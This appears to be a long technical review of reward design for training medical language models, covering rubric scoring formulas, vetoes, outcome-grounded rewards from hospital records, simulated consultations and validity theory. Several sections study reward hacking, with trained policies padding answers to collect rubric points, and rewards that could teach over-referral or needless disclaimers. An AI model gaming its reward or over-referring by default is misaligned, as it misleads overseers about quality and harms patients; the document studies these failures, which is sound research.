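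The table doesn't show that all-or-nothing scoring causes the improvement. In the "one overall score" control, the grader read the whole checklist and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This did as well as ProRubric, and slightly better with an 8-billion-parameter model (47.6 against 45.8). A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3. Removing the failure clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is within the spread between runs. In the rewards that did better, the grader never scores a criterion alone, as in Gunjal and colleagues' best version. However, an overall rating is harder for clinicians to audit because it doesn't record which criterion the answer failed.

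The last two rows support the other explanation. The researchers added one criterion, which asks whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. Under additive scoring this recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping did, and combined with ProRubric it gave the best result in the table. So missing criteria and additive scoring both seem to contribute. The researchers don't count the extra criterion as part of their method, because it asks for nearly what the test measures. It also carried a lot of weight, as much as an average ProRubric group. The grader applied it badly, failing 54.0% of the untrained model's answers as written and only 57.1% after someone deleted the key sentence. The criterion seems to have worked mainly by discouraging long answers.

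No version returned to 54.1, partly because the untrained model writes short, conservative answers, which score well on appropriateness but miss most of the case-specific criteria. ProRubric still adds its groups' scores together, so extra material still raises the total. The model trained with it wrote answers three times as long as the untrained model's.

Fine-tuning on a published set of answers, each the best of six by rubric score, did better on this test. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 and coverage to 35.1, although accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points. The comparison is uneven if a stronger model wrote those answers, but it suggests that a rubric can be a good way to choose training examples even when it's a poor target for reinforcement learning.

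All of these scores come from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and no clinician read the answers. Its verdicts on the consensus criteria match physicians' slightly less well than physicians match each other (a macro F1 of 0.62 against 0.65). Two other graders also found that additive training lowered appropriateness, but by different amounts. Scores fell from 78.0 to 69.8 with one grader and from 33.7 to 14.4 with the other. When models compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's policy to the untrained model in about two-thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%. ProRubric probably does less damage than additive training, but it is unclear whether it gives patients better answers than no training at all.

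### Five formulas for the fever rubric

The fever rubric shows how differently the strict formulas behave. With a veto on A, any answer that doesn't say when a young infant needs urgent assessment earns zero. The A-only answer keeps its 10 points, the answer with A, C and D keeps its 18, and the other two drop to nothing. The mean is now 7 points and the standard deviation 7.55, so the advantage of the A-only answer is (10 − 7) / 7.55, or +0.40. These are the advantages under five formulas:

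| Criteria met | Added up | A worth 20 points | Veto on A | Two groups | Rest depends on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.45 | +0.37 | +0.40 | −0.94 | +0.30 |
| B, C, D, E | +0.45 | −0.37 | −0.93 | +0.47 | −0.78 |
| B, E | −1.34 | −1.36 | −0.93 | −0.94 | −1.02 |
| A, C, D | +1.34 | +1.36 | +1.46 | +1.41 | +1.50 |

The veto handles the two middle answers as a clinician would want. It also gives the same score to the two answers that lack A, so the policy no longer learns that warning signs are worth more than thermometer advice.

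A bigger problem arises when every answer in the group lacks A, because they all tie at zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. If the policy mentions urgent assessment in 5% of its answers, a group of eight will contain no such answer 66% of the time (0.95⁸). The veto is therefore least useful at the start of training, when the policy most needs to learn the behaviour. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran into this problem when it merged each checklist into one all-or-nothing requirement, which left between 63% and 66% of groups with identical rewards. The policy trained this way still reached 36.9 on appropriateness, but its coverage was 1.5 points below ProRubric's.

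An organisation could first fine-tune the policy on a few good examples, so that some answers in most groups pass the veto. It could also fall back on ordinary points when every answer fails, but training would then reinforce the highest-scoring answer even though it leaves out the urgent advice.

A veto also makes a wrong verdict on A more damaging. If the grader overlooks the urgent advice in the answer with A, C and D, that answer's score falls from 18 points to zero and its advantage falls from +1.46 to −0.58, the same as for the answers that lack A. Clinicians should therefore test the grader most thoroughly on the criteria that carry a veto.

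### Higher weights and penalties

Making A worth 20 points also reverses the order of the middle answers and avoids the tie when every answer lacks A. Any value above 14 would have the same effect, because B to E are worth 14 together. Long rubrics are harder to fix this way. In the reweighting control above, the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of the total, and gave no points for formatting or duplicates. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have ended with about 38% of the points, and the policy could still have earned most of its reward from the other criteria. The control's failure is evidence against tripling the weights, but a much larger increase might work.

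Taking 10 points off for missing A gives the same advantages as raising A from 10 points to 20, because GRPO uses only the differences between scores. A penalty adds something new only when it covers a mistake that no other criterion does, such as false reassurance. Even then, the policy can earn the points back by adding more content. If scores also can't go below zero, as with the additive reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, heavily penalized answers tie at zero, as vetoed answers do.

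*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that reweighting criteria led to lower scores than ordinary training. Its method instead ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria each time, using the same selection for every answer in a group so that the scores stay comparable. The model then can't rely on a fixed set of easy points. This reduced reward hacking in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters without lowering their best scores. But for the fever rubric, the random selection would sometimes leave out criterion A, and the reward would then favour the answer with everything except urgent advice. A clinical version should probably never drop a safety criterion.

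### Groups depend on what goes in them

In the "two groups" column, A and D (urgent assessment and warning signs) form one group worth 15 points, and the home-care criteria B, C and E form another worth 9. This works worse than adding the points for each criterion, because the A-only answer earns nothing without the warning signs, while the answer with no urgent advice completes the home-care group and gets a positive advantage.

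The reason lies in how a group changes the value of meeting one more criterion. Suppose for simplicity that the policy meets each criterion independently. Then

gain in expected reward from learning A = (group's points / total points) × chance of meeting the rest of the group

Under addition, learning A is worth 10/24, or 0.42. When A is grouped with D, learning it is worth 15/24 times the chance that the answer includes D. If the policy lists warning signs (D) in 90% of its answers, the value is 0.56, so grouping strengthens the incentive to learn A. At 20%, the value is 0.13, less than a third of the value under addition. A critical requirement therefore belongs in a group with things the policy already does reliably.

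ProRubric leaves these decisions to a language model, and its automatic checks cover only structure, such as whether each criterion appears in exactly one group. In one published example, about a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the 32 criteria form four groups worth 233 points in total. The emergency group is worth 59, so an answer that fails it can still earn 75% of the reward. An answer that sends the patient to hospital but doesn't tell them to avoid eating and drinking gets zero for that group, the same as an answer that calls the situation non-urgent. Few emergency physicians would treat those mistakes as equal, so they need to review the grouping as much as the criteria.

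### Credit that depends on another criterion

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a softer rule. They point out that some criteria should count only when another one holds. A penalty for leaving out a disclaimer, for instance, makes sense mainly if the answer gives clinical advice. Their system, GEAR, has a language model mark such links for each rubric before training. When the condition is missing, the dependent criterion keeps a fraction of its credit: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and nothing if the condition determines whether the criterion applies at all. For a criterion with one condition,

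adjusted score = grader's score × [q + (1 − q) × fraction kept]

where *q* is the adjusted score of the condition, between 0 and 1. With several conditions, GEAR multiplies the brackets together.

Suppose B to E all depend strongly on A. The answer with B to E but no A keeps a fifth of its 14 points, or 2.8. The last column of the table of advantages uses this score. If the grader is 60% confident that A is present, the other criteria keep 68% of their credit, so a doubtful verdict does less harm than under a veto. When every answer lacks A, all the scores shrink by the same factor and GRPO gives the same advantages as it would with additive scoring, so training continues but the model learns nothing about A.

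On 500 HealthBench conversations, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 56.7 with additive scoring, 62.9 with GEAR, and 54.6 with a strict version that removed all dependent credit when a condition failed. The low score is weak evidence against a veto on one safety criterion, because the strict version was much broader. The rubrics averaged about 11 links each, so one doubtful verdict could remove much of the credit an answer had earned. In 300 cases labelled by people, the strict version kept 23% of the dependent credit that answers deserved, while GEAR kept 65%.

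Much of the gain is possible without new software. Lv and colleagues also wrote each condition into the wording of the dependent criterion and added up points as usual. This raised the average score across two models and three benchmarks, only one of them medical, from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Clinicians could write such criteria by hand, for example "gives the dose by weight, and says that a young infant needs urgent assessment first".

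HealthBench adds up points, so its result can't easily reveal the damage that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found with separate criteria. People preferred GEAR's answers in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether they were medically correct. GEAR also can't supply a missing criterion, and a language model might not make thermometer advice depend on urgent assessment.

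### Limits on length

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* already used a length penalty in every run with a rubric grader, yet the trained policies still wrote long answers. The penalty began once an answer passed 4,096 tokens and reached half a point, on a reward that runs from 0 to 1, at the limit of 8,192. The additive policy's answers averaged 11,700 characters, or perhaps 3,000 tokens, so most of them probably avoided the penalty.

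Halving the limit made the answers 42% shorter and left appropriateness almost unchanged. The researchers conclude that length is not the cause. The result shows that trimming a padded answer isn't enough, but the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the experiment didn't test whether cutting them to that length would make them more appropriate.

They came closer to that by strengthening GRPO's existing penalty for drifting away from the untrained model. At the highest setting, the additive policy wrote 4,100-character answers and scored 49.3 on appropriateness, but its coverage was only 1.8 points above the untrained model's, so it had learned little. A milder penalty combined with ProRubric gave 4,900-character answers that scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. The paper treats this as a control, but a cautious clinical organisation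 might prefer it to the main result.

### Criteria written while the model trains

A rubric written in advance can't cover habits the policy develops later. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria during training. For each question, a language model compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier or untrained version. It turns differences missing from the rubric into new criteria with points. After it merges duplicates, about eight criteria remain and join the original rubric for that step.

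Comparing the answers of the model in training with those of the untrained model can reveal criteria missing from the rubric. Rezaei and colleagues show mathematically that the possible error in the direction of training grows with the total weight of the criteria the rubric omits. If the model in the fever example began putting pages of advice before its referral, comparing its answer with the untrained model's short one could produce a new criterion, "puts the urgent advice first".

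Training with human-written rubrics alone gave a 46.4% win rate on AlpacaEval, a public benchmark of everyday requests, and adding the new criteria raised it to 55.0%. After correcting for answer length, the gain was smaller, from 28.0% to between 30.4% and 31.5%. Adding the same fixed list of general requirements to every question did worse than adding the new criteria. None of the training data was clinical, though the expert questions included biology.

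Clinicians couldn't check all these additions, just as they couldn't mark every answer, but they could review the ones that recur and make those permanent. The instructions also require the model to give every new criterion positive points, so it can't add a penalty, though it can still reward an answer for avoiding something, such as needless detail.

### Whether strictness teaches over-referral

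Most safety criteria guard against doing too little. A policy can satisfy them by sending everyone to urgent care, which fills emergency departments and frightens parents whose children are fine. Suppose the policy can't tell whether a case is urgent and the chance that it is equals *p*. Failing to refer an urgent case loses *M* points, and referring a non-urgent one loses *N*. Referring earns more on average when

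p > N / (M + N)

With a veto on the fever rubric, an otherwise complete answer loses all 24 points if it leaves out the urgent advice, so *M* is 24. If a needless referral loses 2 points, the policy does best by referring whenever the chance of an emergency is above 8%. If it loses 6 points, the threshold rises to 20%. If it loses none, the policy does best by referring everyone. GRPO rescales the scores for each question, so the real thresholds will differ, but when *N* is zero no part of the reward discourages referral.

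Clinicians can set *N* by including cases where referral is the wrong answer, such as a two-year-old with a mild fever who is drinking and playing, and by writing a criterion against sending that child to hospital. The wording of the vetoed criterion matters too. Criterion A requires the model to state *when* a young infant needs urgent assessment, which it can do without referring every family. A criterion worded "Sends the parent to urgent care" would reward the referral itself.

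Each form of strictness could encourage excessive caution in its own way:

| Method | How it could teach excessive caution | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Higher weights or penalties | Referring everyone is a reliable way to collect the extra points | Overall scores, not referrals |
| Veto | An omission costs everything and a needless referral may cost nothing | No trial of a veto on one safety criterion |
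| Grouped requirements | In the car-accident example, the emergency group fails for too little urgency but not for too much | The reward for adding a needless test, but not referrals |
| GEAR | If other advice depends on a referral, referring unlocks its points | Overall benchmark scores |
| Length penalty | "Go to hospital" is shorter than explaining when home care is enough | Appropriateness and coverage, not referrals |
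| Criteria added during training | The model writing them may treat each extra warning as an improvement | General and science questions only |

In ProRubric's most relevant measurement, adding an unwarranted high-risk test to an answer barely changed the additive reward (+0.3 points) but lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8 points. That is a good sign, but it describes the reward before training, not what the trained model went on to recommend.

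The closest evidence about a trained policy comes from Mahmoud and colleagues. Their policy met 60.4% of safety-disclaimer criteria, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, up from 25.6%, the largest gain of any type of criterion. The policy had learned to sound more careful, yet the models judging without the rubric rated its answers slightly less safe than before. Some of the new disclaimers were no doubt appropriate, and adding a disclaimer is less serious than sending a patient to hospital.

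The consensus criteria could catch over-referral, since the one for the feverish baby penalizes alarmism as well as delay. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports them as a single average, so a policy that sends too many people to hospital can get the same score as one that sends too few.

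## Rewards based on a patient's later course or a simulated consultation

The rubrics described so far list what their authors expect a good answer to contain. An outcome-grounded reward takes its criteria from the part of a patient's hospital record that shows what happened after a decision. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) built such a reward in *CLR-voyance*, and a public hospital already uses the model they trained with it. Researchers at Google have instead based the reward on whole consultations with simulated patients.

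### Splitting a hospital admission in two

Nagar and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified hospital records. They listed each admission's events in chronological order, including test results, drug doses, transfers and notes, and split the list at a random point, usually near the middle. The policy receives only the events before the split, without the diagnostic codes, which would reveal the answer. Another model, Qwen3-32B, receives both parts and writes a question that a clinician might face at that moment about diagnosis, treatment, procedures or how to act under uncertainty.

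For example, the first part might show a patient taking vancomycin, an antibiotic that the kidneys clear from the body, while their kidney function gets worse. The second part might show that the team lowered the dose. Qwen3-32B could then generate a question about whether the dose needs to change, with the lower dose as the reference answer and a citation to the later prescription. Its instructions require that the policy can answer the question from the first part alone and that at least one later event supports the reference answer.

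Qwen3-32B also writes a rubric for the case, in which each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. It then grades the policy's answers with the reference answer in view:

reward = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points, limited to between 0 and 1

Training adds smaller rewards for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. The policy's input never includes the later events, the reference answer or the rubric.

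In the vancomycin case, an invented rubric might give 8 points for lowering the dose, 5 for citing the kidney results and −7 for advising the team to keep the current dose. An answer that lowers the dose and cites the results gets 13 of 13 points, so its reward is 1. One that cites the results but keeps the dose gets −2 points, so its reward is 0. An irrelevant answer also gets 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish it from harmful advice.

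### Most of the gain came from merging

The finished model, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 84.91% on 7,927 test questions, compared with 77.83% for GPT-5. Reinforcement learning accounts for less of this than the headline suggests. These are the scores for the two models that Nagar and colleagues trained:

| Stage | Qwen3-8B | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.28% | 27.01% |
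| Fine-tuned on the reference answers | 52.36% | 52.89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.95% | 63.40% |
| Reinforcement learning, then merging | 84.91% | 63.35% |

Reinforcement learning added 2.67 points to Qwen3-8B's score, which brought it level with GPT-5, and merging added a further 6.96. Specialised training can erode a model's general abilities, so the researchers compared the weights before and after reinforcement learning, kept roughly the largest 15% of the changes and undid the rest. They suggest that this restored some of the original model's vocabulary, such as correct drug names, but it is still surprising that the merged model did so much better than either model it came from. Merging did not improve MedGemma-4B's total score, but reinforcement learning more than doubled it. Part of that rise came from learning to lay out an answer properly, since fine-tuning on the reference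 answers also helped this model.

Fine-tuning hurt Qwen3-8B because the model learned to give short answers that named a single action. Using the record to write criteria worked better than training the model to copy what the team did, at least on a test that gives points for covering many criteria.

None of these comparisons shows that the later part of the record helped. The researchers don't report training another policy on rubrics written from the first part alone, which would have tested this. The test used the same rubric writer and grader as the training, which gave their model an advantage over GPT-5. Their model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5, and its biggest lead was 21 points on completeness. The policies trained on ordinary rubrics in the previous section showed the same pattern.

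HealthBench is a somewhat more independent test, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score on it rose from 0.364 to 0.415. Nagar and colleagues didn't train on HealthBench, but their instructions to the rubric writer include criteria modelled on its 34 consensus criteria.

### Two views of a long answer

Four physicians assessed the model: two orthopaedic surgeons and two family physicians, with one senior and one junior doctor in each pair. The surgeons read cases that mentioned the spine or orthopaedics, and the family physicians read cases that mentioned obesity or weight. They first chose the better of two unlabelled answers. The table gives the share of choices that favoured the trained model:

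| Compared with | Spine group | Obesity group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 89.5% | 62.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, an open medical model | 94.2% | 82.2% |

The physicians' comments help explain the difference. One surgeon wanted answers to cover every possibility, because "missing something is medical negligence" and a doctor can face charges for it. A family physician wanted the answer first, followed by the few most important tests, because clinics don't have the resources to order every test.

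The 48.0% also doesn't show how much the two family physicians in the obesity group disagreed. Both judged 97 of the comparisons with GPT-5, and they chose the same answer in 27 and opposite answers in 69. If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed about half the time, so they seem to have wanted different things from an answer. They preferred GPT-5 in 17 of the 27 cases where they agreed.

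The spine group's strong preference is also hard to interpret. The surgeons' median times per case were 13 and 18 seconds, but an answer of 8,300 characters takes several minutes to read. Unless much of their reading went untimed, they often decided after a quick look. When both surgeons agreed, they chose the longer answer 98.7% of the time, though they may have had good reasons to prefer thorough answers.

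*CLR-voyance* is also unclear about what the physicians could see. According to one appendix, they saw only the patient's history and the two answers, but another describes a screen that also showed the later events and the reference answer. If the second description is correct, physicians could have favoured whichever answer was closer to what the team did.

### What the physicians changed

The physicians then edited the rubrics, in 230 reviews covering 101 patients. They marked 89.1% of the criteria as relevant (94.0% in the obesity group and 83.1% in the spine group). The family physicians made no additions or wording changes, while one surgeon made all 30 additions and 33 of the 38 wording changes. In several of the additions, the surgeon asked the model to recommend examining the patient first or to recognise that the patient had just had spinal surgery. The researchers put edited rubrics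 into the rubric writer's prompt as examples, so one surgeon's habits could influence many later rewards.

Both groups moved accuracy and completeness to the top of the list. They couldn't change the points in the software, so we don't know how much more those criteria should have counted. The reviews contained only 71 criteria that took points away. The physicians considered most of them irrelevant to the case and kept just 27.

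Finally, the physicians graded the trained model's answers with the edited rubrics. The verdicts of the grader, Qwen3-32B, agreed with theirs at a kappa of about 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The physicians agreed with each other at 0.70. The grader's verdicts matched the physicians' better on accuracy (0.53) than on communication (0.24).

The grader's score for an answer differed from the physicians' by an average of 0.16 on the reward's scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the trained model and GPT-5 was only 0.07. Averaging over thousands of questions reduces random errors, but GRPO compared eight answers at a time here, so an error of 0.16 can easily change which of them it reinforces.

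In their written comments, the physicians reported more alarming errors. One family physician found fourteen cases in which the model described a 45-year-old man having a heart attack when the patient was someone else, such as a 74-year-old woman. Some answers recommended aggressive heart treatment that nothing in the record supported. A surgeon found that the model had described a 91-year-old patient as 45. The researchers suspect that the original model had memorised a case from its earlier training. Physicians also noted that the model proposed new drugs without mentioning those the patient already took, which could lead to a dangerous interaction.

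### Six months in a hospital

CLR-voyance has drafted parts of inpatient notes at a partner public hospital for more than six months. Clinicians choose which parts of their note template it drafts, such as the assessment and the plan, and can edit each draft before saving it. An earlier model, trained with fine-tuning and DPO on notes from the hospital's network, learned the clinicians' style but did poorly on the sections that required reasoning.

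Nagar and colleagues report that the system has processed over 1.03 trillion tokens and drafts thousands of notes a day. They describe clinicians' feedback in the pilot as positive but give no figures. They don't report, in the main text or the deployment appendix, how often clinicians corrected or rejected drafts, how many errors remained in saved notes, or whether patients did better or worse. The volume shows that the hospital relies on the system, but it isn't evidence of safety or benefit. Given the invented heart attacks in the physicians' study, the first things to measure would be how often similar errors appear in live drafts and how often clinicians notice them.

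### Whether the team was right

The "outcome-grounded" reward in *CLR-voyance* depends mostly on what the record shows next, rather than on whether the patient recovered. The next entry may be a fact about the patient or a choice by the clinical team. If a blood culture later grows a particular bacterium, that is good evidence about the infection however well the team performed. But if the team waited another day before operating, the record doesn't show whether waiting was the right choice.

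The trained model's lead over GPT-5 was smallest on diagnosis, at 2.7 points, and largest on procedures, at 8.0. Nagar and colleagues say this is because the correct procedure depends most directly on what the team did next. But the same result would appear if the model had simply learned the habits of the clinicians in the database. Those habits, even if good, may not suit another hospital.

A good result can also follow a bad decision. Suppose a doctor sends a feverish three-week-old home without any tests, and the baby recovers. A rubric based on that record could reward sending the next baby home. A reasonable decision may also turn out to have been unnecessary, as when a team gives a baby antibiotics as a precaution until tests rule out a serious infection. Qwen3-32B writes the criteria from a record that includes the later results, so it has to disregard them to judge what was reasonable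 at the time. The physicians' review found that some criteria still quoted later events, which could penalise a sensible answer.

### What the missing patients could have taught

Nagar and colleagues excluded every admission followed by death or readmission within two years, so that the later events would reflect successful care rather than harm. This probably removes some bad decisions, but the remaining ones may still be wrong.

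Suppose 1,000 similar patients received treatment A, and 60% of them survived for two years without returning to hospital. Another 100 received treatment B, and 90% of them had the same good result. Excluding patients with bad results leaves 600 who had A and 90 who had B. If each reference answer follows what the patient received, 87% of the answers recommend A, the worse treatment. Without the exclusion, 91% would. The reward mainly reflects how common a treatment was, and the data omit the 400 patients who had bad results after A.

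A policy trained this way can't compare decisions that ended well with similar ones that ended in death or readmission. Some information about harm remains, because patients can have a complication, recover and never be readmitted. Otherwise the policy learns about harm from the rubric's penalties, which are few and depend heavily on Qwen3-32B's general medical knowledge. For harm, the reward is therefore no better grounded than any other rubric written by a language model.

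The exclusion also leaves few patients with advanced cancer or severe heart failure in the training data, because they often return to hospital or die within two years. The policy therefore gets little training in deciding when to stop aggressive treatment, although a hospital that uses it for inpatient notes will have many of these patients. Some of the excluded care was probably excellent, since a patient can die of something unrelated or come back for a planned operation.

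The physicians in the study could have tested whether the recorded care was right, but they were instructed not to grade the reference answer. They could reject a question as clinically irrelevant, but did so only once in about 1,000 comparisons and never in the rubric reviews. This is good evidence that the questions made sense, but it doesn't show that the team had answered them well.

Recorded care may be an adequate standard for routine decisions where most teams follow an accepted rule, such as adjusting a dose for poor kidney function. It is a much weaker standard where practice varies or is changing. A clinical organisation could have clinicians answer a sample of the questions before they see what the team did, and have any disagreements adjudicated. It could also review the cases where the patient died or was readmitted, ask clinicians which decisions contributed, and write penalties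 for those decisions.

### Rewarding a whole consultation

A policy trained on patient records can't find out anything the care team didn't write down, such as whether the patient has travelled recently, but it can ask a simulated patient. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in text consultations with patients played by another copy of the same model. A consultation can include up to 60 messages from the patient. The policy then submits a diagnosis, an urgency level, a management plan and a note, and receives one reward for the whole consultation.

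Gemini 3.1 Pro generated about 57,000 cases, each with a personality, a medical history and a correct diagnosis. In one, Wendi, a 33-year-old woman, has swollen lips. The cause is lisinopril, a blood pressure drug she started two weeks ago, but she mentions only "a blood pressure pill" unless the model being trained asks which one. In the published example, the model asks, identifies the reaction, recommends emergency care and plans to stop the drug.

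Gemini 3.1 Pro also grades each consultation, with the correct diagnosis in view. It scores six qualities, which the training program converts to a scale from 0 to 1:

reward = 3 × (3/9 management + 2/9 diagnosis + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style) − penalties

Penalties total at most 3 points. The model loses 3 points for recommending something dangerous for the patient and 2 for inventing part of their history. A small further penalty begins at 30 turns. Some cases are adversarial, meaning that the patient hides or plays down something important, or pushes for unsafe care. In these cases, the model also loses 3 points for missing a red flag (a warning sign of serious illness), which is enough to cancel out a perfect score.

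This is almost as strict as a veto. Unlike a veto, it can still give different scores to two consultations that both miss the red flag, because the reward can fall to −3, so the policy keeps learning from them. However, only about 2% of the training mix was adversarial.

### Fewer missed warnings, by the training rubric

Liévin and colleagues tested the policy on 200 new adversarial cases. The share with a good list of possible diagnoses, including the correct one, rose from 81.0% to 88.0%. In 200 ordinary cases, it rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%. The adversarial cases also gave these failure rates:

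| Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a red flag | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Took or advised an action that was unsafe for the patient | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Set the urgency too low | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Missed red flags fell by 31% in relative terms, but the trained policy still missed a red flag in nearly a third of these cases. The small changes in unsafe actions and low urgency could be due to chance. These figures all come from the automated rubric that supplied the reward, and Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that the figures mainly show the policy learning to raise its training score. They also report that their automated graders are biased towards the trained model.

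The rubric has a specific penalty for too little urgency but none for too much, which could encourage the over-referral described in the previous section. The general urgency score should be lower for either error, and the share of adversarial cases that scored well on it rose from 90.0% to 96.5%. This is mildly reassuring, although the paper doesn't give a separate rate for unnecessary referrals.

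Stronger evidence comes from physicians who compared the trained and untrained models in 97 other cases without knowing which was which. Clinicians had designed these cases, and both models ran inside software that engineers had tuned for the untrained one. The physicians preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of comparisons. Its largest advantage was in gathering complete information, where they preferred it in 90.7%. They judged its management plan safer in 42.3% and saw no difference in safety in 54.6%. The two models did about equally well at avoiding invented information.

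These results are more convincing than the rubric scores because the physicians' judgements played no part in the reward. But they only compare the two models, so they don't show that either is good enough to see patients, and the patients were simulated. In two outside tests of diagnosis, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on exam-style cases and from 53.5% to 60.0% on cases drawn from MIMIC-IV records, but either increase could be due to chance.

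### What a simulated patient can stand for

Simulated patients are a good way for a policy to practise asking questions. They can be terse or frightened, misunderstand medical words, and withhold a fact until the policy asks about it directly. No one is harmed when the policy misses a heart attack, so the training can include the disasters that *CLR-voyance* leaves out. The designer also knows the correct diagnosis, because it is part of the case.

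Simulated consultations are a much poorer guide to treatment. In *ResidencyRL*, the policy can order tests and stop drugs, but it never receives the test results or any information on whether the patient improved. The reward for a management plan is therefore a grader's opinion of the plan, as with an ordinary rubric. The policy also can't examine the patient or hear them struggling for breath. All the simulated patients speak English and live in the United States.

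The conversation is also simpler than a real one. Wendi always knows the name of her pill and gives it when the policy asks the right question. A real patient may forget it, name the wrong drug, or mention it unprompted while talking about something else. During training, the median length of the policy's consultations grew from about 18 turns to 23. Longer consultations make sense when cases often contain a hidden fact, but they could tire patients whose cases have none. Oncologists who reviewed 100 simulated cancer consultations found that the trained model often asked several questions at once, which might overwhelm someone facing a possible cancer diagnosis. A simulated patient answers the first question and ignores the rest.

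*PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) introduces another simulator and notes that existing ones often fail to cover the full range of patients clinicians meet. Physicians in the *ResidencyRL* study judged 99 of 100 cases realistic. The conversations were therefore believable to read, but real patients may not hide the same facts as often or reveal them in response to the same questions.

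Gemini models wrote the cases, played the patients and graded the results, and the policy is also a Gemini model. If these models share an error about how a disease presents, the cases will contain it, the simulated patients will reproduce it and the grader will reward the policy for agreeing with it. Clinicians who write or check the cases can catch some of these errors. They could also turn the deaths and readmissions missing from *CLR-voyance* into simulated cases, so that the policy at least has to ask the questions that might have changed the decision. Only a trial can show what would happen to a real patient who followed the policy's advice.

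## What it takes to show that a reward measures clinical quality

Saying that a reward captures clinical quality makes several claims at once. Developers usually defend a reward by reporting that the trained model scores higher on a test, which is evidence for only some of those claims. Examination designers face a similar problem, because a high mark is useful only if it reflects ability outside the examination. Their theory of validity provides a way to separate the claims and test each one.

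### What validity means

A *construct* is the quality a test is meant to measure. For a medical licensing examination, the construct might be readiness to practise. For a reward, it is the clinical quality of an answer. The psychologist Samuel Messick, whose 1989 chapter on validity shaped the field, described two ways in which a score can fail to measure its construct accurately. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test leaves out part of the quality. The fever rubric has no criterion against frightening the parent, so an answer loses no points for being alarmist. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, the score changes with something that isn't part of the quality, such as length or a phrase that the grader overrates.

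Messick also argued that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score and to what they do with it, not to the test itself. A rubric may therefore be good enough for choosing between two finished models that never trained on it but unsuitable as a reward, because a model trained on the rubric can learn to exploit its gaps.

Michael Kane, another American measurement theorist, turned these ideas into a procedure. The developer first writes an *interpretation/use argument*, which sets out every step from performance on the test to the decision that depends on it. Those steps are then evaluated in a *validity argument*, with the most effort going to the most doubtful ones. For an examination, the steps are roughly that the marking is fair, that the candidate would do as well on other questions, and that the marks predict performance at work.

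### The argument in six premises

A similar argument for a reward needs six premises:

| Premise | A test that could refute it | Common weak substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the criteria cover what matters | Other clinicians write their own criteria and list harmful faults that the rubric can't record | Experts confirm that the listed criteria are relevant |
| Shared standard: clinicians agree enough about what is good | Clinicians from different specialties and settings rank the same answers independently | One panel discusses the cases and reports its consensus |
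| Grading: the grader applies the criteria as clinicians would | Clinicians alter answers in known ways and see whether the verdicts change | The grader has high overall agreement, or gives the same verdict twice |
| Combination: the total score ranks answers as clinicians would | Clinicians choose between answers from the same policy without seeing the scores | The score ranks strong models above weak ones |
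| Training: the ranking survives training | Clinicians compare the trained and untrained models blind, and other authors' criteria supply a second score | The reward rises, or the score rises on new questions with the same authors and grader |
| Care: better-ranked answers improve care | A trial compares care with two models trained on different rewards | Physicians approve of the answers |

The conclusion depends on all six premises. Someone who is 90% sure of each, with independent doubts, should be only 53% sure that they all hold. Strength in one premise can't make up for weakness in another, since even a perfect grader will reward the wrong answer if the rubric leaves out urgent assessment. The substitutes in the last column are weak evidence because they can give good results when the premise is false. For example, experts can approve every criterion on a list that leaves out the most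 important one.

### Criteria from clinicians who haven't seen the rubric

To test coverage, an organisation could give 200 patient questions to a second group of clinicians, preferably from another hospital. These clinicians would write criteria without seeing the training rubric, then read the trained policy's answers and note every fault that could hurt a patient. If the same kind of fault keeps appearing and the training rubric has no criterion for it, coverage fails for those cases. The new criteria should stay out of training, because the organisation can also use them to test whether the policy has improved in ways its reward didn't measure.

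Clinical rubrics may well lack a criterion for unnecessary testing. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* describes a study in which 20 language models wrote care plans from 200 outpatient and emergency notes. The models' plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. Physicians had ordered no diagnostic tests in about two-thirds of the cases, and the models added tests in 45% to 79% of those. A rubric that mostly lists what a good answer includes would rarely penalize these added tests. Penalizing all testing would also be wrong, because nearly a fifth of the models' plans followed guidelines and included something the physician had left out.

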